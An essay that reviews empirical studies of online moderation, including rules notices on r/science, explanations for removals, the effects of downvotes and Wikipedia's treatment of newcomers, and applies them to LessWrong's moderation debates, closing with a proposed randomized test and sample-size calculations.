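The best test of anything like the guidelines that LessWrong authors can show to commenters took place in 2016 on r/science, a section of Reddit with 13.5 million subscribers. In the month before the test, its 1,200 or so volunteer moderators removed roughly 52% of newcomers' comments. J. Nathan Matias, then a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, had software pin a notice to the top of randomly chosen discussions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and anything off-topic. The moderators arranged not to know which discussions carried the notice, so it couldn't affect their decisions.

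The 29-day experiment covered 2,190 discussions of scientific papers, with 18,264 comments by newcomers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports that posting the rules increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70% on average and raised the chance that a newcomer's comment would follow the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5%.

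Suppose newcomers would have written 100 comments without the notice, and 52 of those would have followed the rules. With the notice, they write 170, of which about 104 follow the rules and 66 don't. Readers get twice as many acceptable comments, but moderators have about 40% more to remove.

In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, Matias (2019) presents the result as evidence that a community can prevent unruly behaviour. But his software recorded only people who commented, so he can't tell whether individuals behaved better or better-behaved people joined in.

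The notice may have had the opposite effect in r/science's question-and-answer sessions with prominent scientists. In an earlier analysis, Matias estimated that posting the rules there cut newcomers' comments by about 65%. This is much weaker evidence, because he hadn't planned the comparison and had only 24 sessions. The notice in those sessions was longer and told students and academics how to get a badge showing their expertise. He suggested that this might have convinced some people that the forum wasn't for them. The Alignment Forum has its own members and separate karma, so it is more like those sessions than like an ordinary r/science discussion.

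The main result may also not carry over to LessWrong because r/science banned jokes and memes, which anyone can recognise, and had enough moderators to enforce the ban. People could disagree much more about whether a comment violated a notice asking them not to imply that an author is a fool.

A notice without enforcement may do little. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024, *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*) showed 4,081 people an imitation social media feed and tested seven messages that appeared on entry. Some messages described what other users do or approve of, while others tried to calm people down or encourage empathy. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. However, the participants were reacting to other people's posts and had none of their own at risk of removal.

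### Explaining a removal

LessWrong's moderators usually explain why they rejected a first post, but they have often given little reason for a manual rate limit. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied the effects of explanations on Reddit. In a sample of 32 million posts, they sorted moderators' explanations by topic and looked at how often the same users posted afterwards and how often moderators removed those posts. They concluded that educating people instead of punishing them can improve a community.

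However, moderators chose which users got an explanation. If they tended to choose users who seemed worth keeping, those users might have done better even without one.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver et al., 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it happened. People who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to post again. This fits Gerald Monroe's complaint that LessWrong's moderators limited him without showing him which comments they meant.

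In Oliver Habryka's experience, by contrast, individual feedback rarely helped people much. Both findings may be right. People can stop joking as soon as they learn that r/science removes jokes, but they may have no idea how to fix their reasoning when told it is muddled. The explanation might still make them feel better treated, which affects whether they come back.

*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) reports that explanations for removals also significantly change the behavior of people who merely see them, and recommends that moderators put more effort into explaining removals. This is a reason for LessWrong to keep its public log of rejected posts and to write reasons there that a stranger can understand.

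The best wording for a rejection probably depends on the reader. *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (2012) describes an experiment with different versions of the prewritten messages Wikipedia sends to newcomers when other editors reject their work. The most effective version depended on why the newcomer had joined. On LessWrong, a teenager hoping to learn and an economist with a finished paper get the same standard paragraph explaining a rejection, unless a moderator adds a personal note.

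### What downvotes do

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) found that downvotes neither taught writers to do better nor led bad writers to post less on four news sites: CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. People who defend downvotes usually assume that they do one or the other. The data covered 42 million comments and about 140 million votes from March 2012 to August 2013.

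The researchers needed to separate the effect of votes from the quality of the writing, since bad writers get more downvotes and probably go on writing badly. They trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone. They then paired users with similar histories who had written comments of the same predicted quality, one received well and the other badly, and compared the two users' next three comments. On CNN, this gave them 35,640 pairs.

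The users whose comments had gone down badly wrote worse ones afterwards, and praise made no consistent difference. The effect on quality was small, but the effects on activity were larger:

| How readers received the comment | Change in how often the user posted |
|---|---|
| Well | 20% more often |
| Badly | 30% more often |
| No feedback | 15% less often |

Users who got a bad reception were also more likely to downvote others in the following week. Those who got no feedback were the most likely to leave.

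Readers also seemed to vote on the person, not only the comment. When a user was badly received on CNN, their later comments in the same discussion scored 48 percentage points lower than a model predicted from their wording. LessWrong asks its users to judge the comment, not the writer, and Habryka suspects that scores deep in an argument are unreliable. The CNN result gives both concerns some support, though the model may have missed things that readers saw.

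The model is the weakest part of the study, because its predictions correlated with actual votes at only 0.22. It did not account for whether a claim was true or whether the writer was having a bad day, which could explain both the downvotes and what they wrote in their next three comments. The study counted a reception as "bad" if the comment's share of upvotes fell in the bottom quarter for its site, so on Breitbart, where readers upvoted nearly everything, a comment with about 95% upvotes could count as badly received.

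The 30% increase in posting is unlikely to carry over to LessWrong, because the site's automatic limits would stop a heavily downvoted user from posting that much more. The finding about silence is more relevant. If it holds on LessWrong, the doctoral student is more likely to give up when nobody responds to her essay than when somebody attacks it. But Cheng and colleagues couldn't fully control for how likely people already were to leave, and they studied votes, not sharp questions that an author feels obliged to answer.

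In the same study, 66 online workers also rated how they would feel about receiving various numbers of upvotes and downvotes. The proportion of upvotes explained 92% of the variation in their ratings, and the net score, which LessWrong's limits use, explained 88%. This gives some support to the EA Forum user who wanted to base limits on the proportion of negative votes, but the difference is small.

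### Newcomers whose work gets rejected

Any Wikipedia editor can revert someone else's edit, usually with less effort than the edit took. Habryka complains that writing a critical comment likewise takes less effort than answering it.

*Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) compared Wikipedia editors' activity in the week before an edit with their activity in the four weeks after it. The sample was 200,000 edits that other editors had reverted, excluding vandalism, and 200,000 that nobody had reverted, each by a different person.

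Reverts discouraged Wikipedia editors. In a statistical model by Halfaker and his co-authors, the odds that an editor kept going were about half as high after a revert, with a smaller drop for editors who had been on the site longer. But those who stayed did better work, measured by how long their words survived before someone removed them. Overall, the researchers estimated that Wikipedia gained more good work from reverts than it lost by driving people away. The damage was greatest when a much more experienced editor reverted a newcomer.

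In the LessWrong dispute, Zack M. Davis could cite the overall gain here, and the moderators could cite the result for newcomers. Blunt criticism could be worthwhile between established users and still do harm when a veteran with 10,000 karma directs it at someone's first essay.

The result is hard to apply to LessWrong for two reasons. A Wikipedia edit can take a minute, while an essay may take weeks, so an author has more to lose from a bad reception. And an editor whose changes survive longer may simply have become more cautious. Halfaker and his co-authors therefore tracked how bold people's edits were, but a forum that wants new ideas should worry about caution more than an encyclopedia does.

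The number of active Wikipedia editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. A later paper, *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), examined whether newcomers had got worse or the site had become harder on them. It identified "desirable" newcomers, whose first few edits showed that they were trying to contribute, and counted them as surviving if they edited again between two and six months after their first session.

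The proportion of desirable newcomers had stayed steady for years, but fewer and fewer of them kept editing. Other editors were rejecting more of their work, and newcomers whose work was rejected were more likely to leave. Automated tools made the effect worse. By mid-2008, 75% of new users received their first message from such a tool, and many of those messages were warnings.

Halfaker and colleagues observe that when Wikipedia had plenty of contributors, rejecting a few good edits seemed acceptable if it meant removing bad ones. Ruby Bloom made almost the same argument when LessWrong tightened its standards in 2023. Wikipedia's history shows the risk of keeping strict rules after the influx of contributors ends.

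But Wikipedia did not have to deal with a flood of essays by language models, and it needs tens of thousands of people to maintain millions of articles. LessWrong could do well with a few hundred good writers. It could still copy the method by having experienced users pick out promising first posts, then checking a year later how many of their authors were still writing.

### Inviting newcomers to ask for help

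Wikipedia also has a friendly help forum called the Teahouse, where experienced editors answer beginners' questions. LessWrong's open threads for basic AI questions have a similar purpose, though moderators mostly send people there after turning down their posts.

Early studies of the Teahouse compared invited newcomers who visited with invited newcomers who didn't. People who visit may already be more motivated, so this comparison is weak evidence of the forum's effect. A later trial avoided the problem by comparing all the newcomers the software invited, whether or not they visited, with similar newcomers it didn't invite. Wikimedia Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015) reports a sample of 11,674 invited newcomers and 3,092 others. All had made at least five edits within 48 hours of registering, and none had received a serious warning.

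In preliminary results, newcomers invited to the Wikipedia Teahouse were over 10% more likely to have made at least one edit three to four weeks later, and at least five edits between two and six months later. The first result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had planned six such comparisons, so one or two could easily have been significant by chance. The final analysis, in *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention* (Morgan and Halfaker, 2018), gave firmer evidence that invited newcomers had higher retention in both the short and the long term, whether or not they had been very active at first.

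Inviting newcomers to a friendly place therefore seems to help a little. LessWrong may not want the same effect, because the guests at Wikipedia's Teahouse had already shown some competence, and the people LessWrong sends to its open threads usually haven't. LessWrong would be closer to Wikipedia's approach if it invited newcomers whose first posts had just passed review.

How much people like a feature is also a poor guide to whether it works. Wikipedia once offered new editors a tutorial designed as a game. *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia*, from the Community Data Science Collective, reports that users loved it, but a randomized experiment found no effect on how much they contributed afterwards. LessWrong's moderators should be equally wary of judging a rule by how many people thank them for it.

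### Whether criticism produces fewer ideas

None of these studies measures whether criticism stops people from having ideas. Many organisations assume it does, and people running brainstorming sessions traditionally tell participants not to criticise. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues tested this assumption in the United States and France.

They asked groups of five students to suggest ways of reducing traffic congestion. One member wrote the ideas down while the other four talked for 20 minutes. Some groups received no further instructions, some were to avoid criticism, and others heard that they should debate and even criticise one another's ideas. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, report these averages:

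| Ideas per group | No further instructions | Told not to criticise | Told to debate and criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 52 groups | 19.8 | 23.7 | 24.8 |
| France, 39 groups | 15.5 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| Both countries | 17.9 | 21.2 | 23.1 |

Groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas than groups given no instructions. They also produced more than groups that avoided criticism, but that difference could easily be chance. It became significant only when the researchers credited each person with a quarter of their group's ideas and added the ideas that person wrote down alone afterwards. That analysis treated the four members of each group as independent even though they shared a group score, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

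The published version, *The liberating role of conflict in group creativity* (2004), is often useful to people who defend criticism, and it counts against the belief that any criticism stifles ideas. But the researchers counted ideas without judging their quality. Everyone in the debating groups also knew that criticism was part of the task, which Nemeth and her colleagues suggest may have made it feel less personal. A LessWrong author who reads "Hm." under an essay doesn't have that reassurance. The students also couldn't leave, so the experiment couldn't show whether criticism drives people away.

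A later study, *Task conflict and team creativity*, covered 71 information technology project teams in greater China. Teams that disagreed moderately about the work were more creative than those that disagreed a little or a lot. This pattern was strongest early in a project, and later on disagreement made no difference.

This partly supports Said Achmiz's preference for questioning ideas before people build on them. It also supports Duncan Sabien's worry that a forum can have too many critics. However, members of a project team know each other and share a deadline, and disagreement about a task differs from a stranger's sarcasm.

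### What the two forums publish

Outsiders can learn more about LessWrong than about most forums, but they have to do the counting themselves. Rejection figures are missing, and the team does not seem to publish regular counts of how many authors stay or how many people its automatic limits affect.

| Question | What anyone can look up | What only the team or the people involved could add |
|---|---|---|
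| How strict is first-post review? | Rejected posts in the public log, and new authors' first posts on the site | Exact totals, including the spam that the log leaves out |
| Do authors keep writing? | The author and date of each public post and comment | Why people stopped, and what they drafted but never published |
| Do rate limits improve people's comments? | The current rules, and the scores of later comments | A full history of who was under which limit |
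| Do readers vote on the writer or on the comment? | The total score and the number of votes | Who cast each vote |
| Do authors ban useful critics? | The log of deletions and bans, which has sometimes been incomplete | Authors' reasons, and critics who never commented |

The Alignment Forum publishes less data than LessWrong. Its guide gives a rough estimate of its membership, and anyone can count its posts on LessWrong, but it doesn't seem to publish how many people apply or how many it rejects.

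The public record is enough to check the claim that Achmiz's comments discouraged people from posting. A researcher could compare authors whose posts he often commented on in the two years before his August 2025 ban with authors who wrote about as much but rarely heard from him. If the claim is right, the first group should have started posting more after the ban, relative to the second. As with the exit survey, the researcher would have to choose the groups before looking at the results. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because the two groups may write about different subjects and the stricter rules on AI writing in 2026 may have affected one of them more.

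### A test a moderator could run

Suppose the team wants to know whether a rule about criticism would help new authors to stay. A notice above the comment box could read, "If you think something is wrong, say what it is and why it matters." The test would have four steps:

1. When somebody's first post passes review, the software puts the author in one of two groups at random. One group's posts carry the notice for six months and the other group's don't.
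2. After six months, the team counts how many authors in each group have published a second post.
3. It counts everyone in both groups, including authors whose posts got no comments, just as the Teahouse trial counted newcomers who never visited.
4. The team publishes its plan beforehand, with the result that would persuade it to keep the notice.

The number of authors needed depends on how big an effect the team wants to detect. If p is the share who post again without the notice and q is the share who post again with it, each group needs about 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)² authors. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. A starting guess for p is 30%, which the team could replace with the true figure from its own records.

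| Share who post again with the notice | Authors needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90 |
| 40% | 350 |
| 35% | 1,370 |
| 33% | 3,760 |

The effect in the last row is roughly the size of the one in the Teahouse trial, and LessWrong would need more than 7,500 new authors to detect it. It would be more realistic to look for a rise to 40%. If 60 people a month qualified, the team would have enough after about a year and would then wait six months for the last of their results. If it found no difference, it could conclude only that the notice probably doesn't have a large effect.

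The same commenters would see posts with and without the notice. If they picked up the habit it encourages and applied it to every post, the two groups of posts would differ less and the notice would look less useful than it was.

The team would also need to check that the notice hadn't stopped people from pointing out mistakes, since Davis and Achmiz would expect it to. Experienced users could read posts from both groups, without seeing the notice or the comments, until they had found 100 in each group with a serious flaw. The team could then count how often commenters had pointed out the flaw. If commenters normally point out half of such flaws, 100 posts per group would be enough to detect a fall to 30%, but detecting a fall to 40% would take nearly 400.
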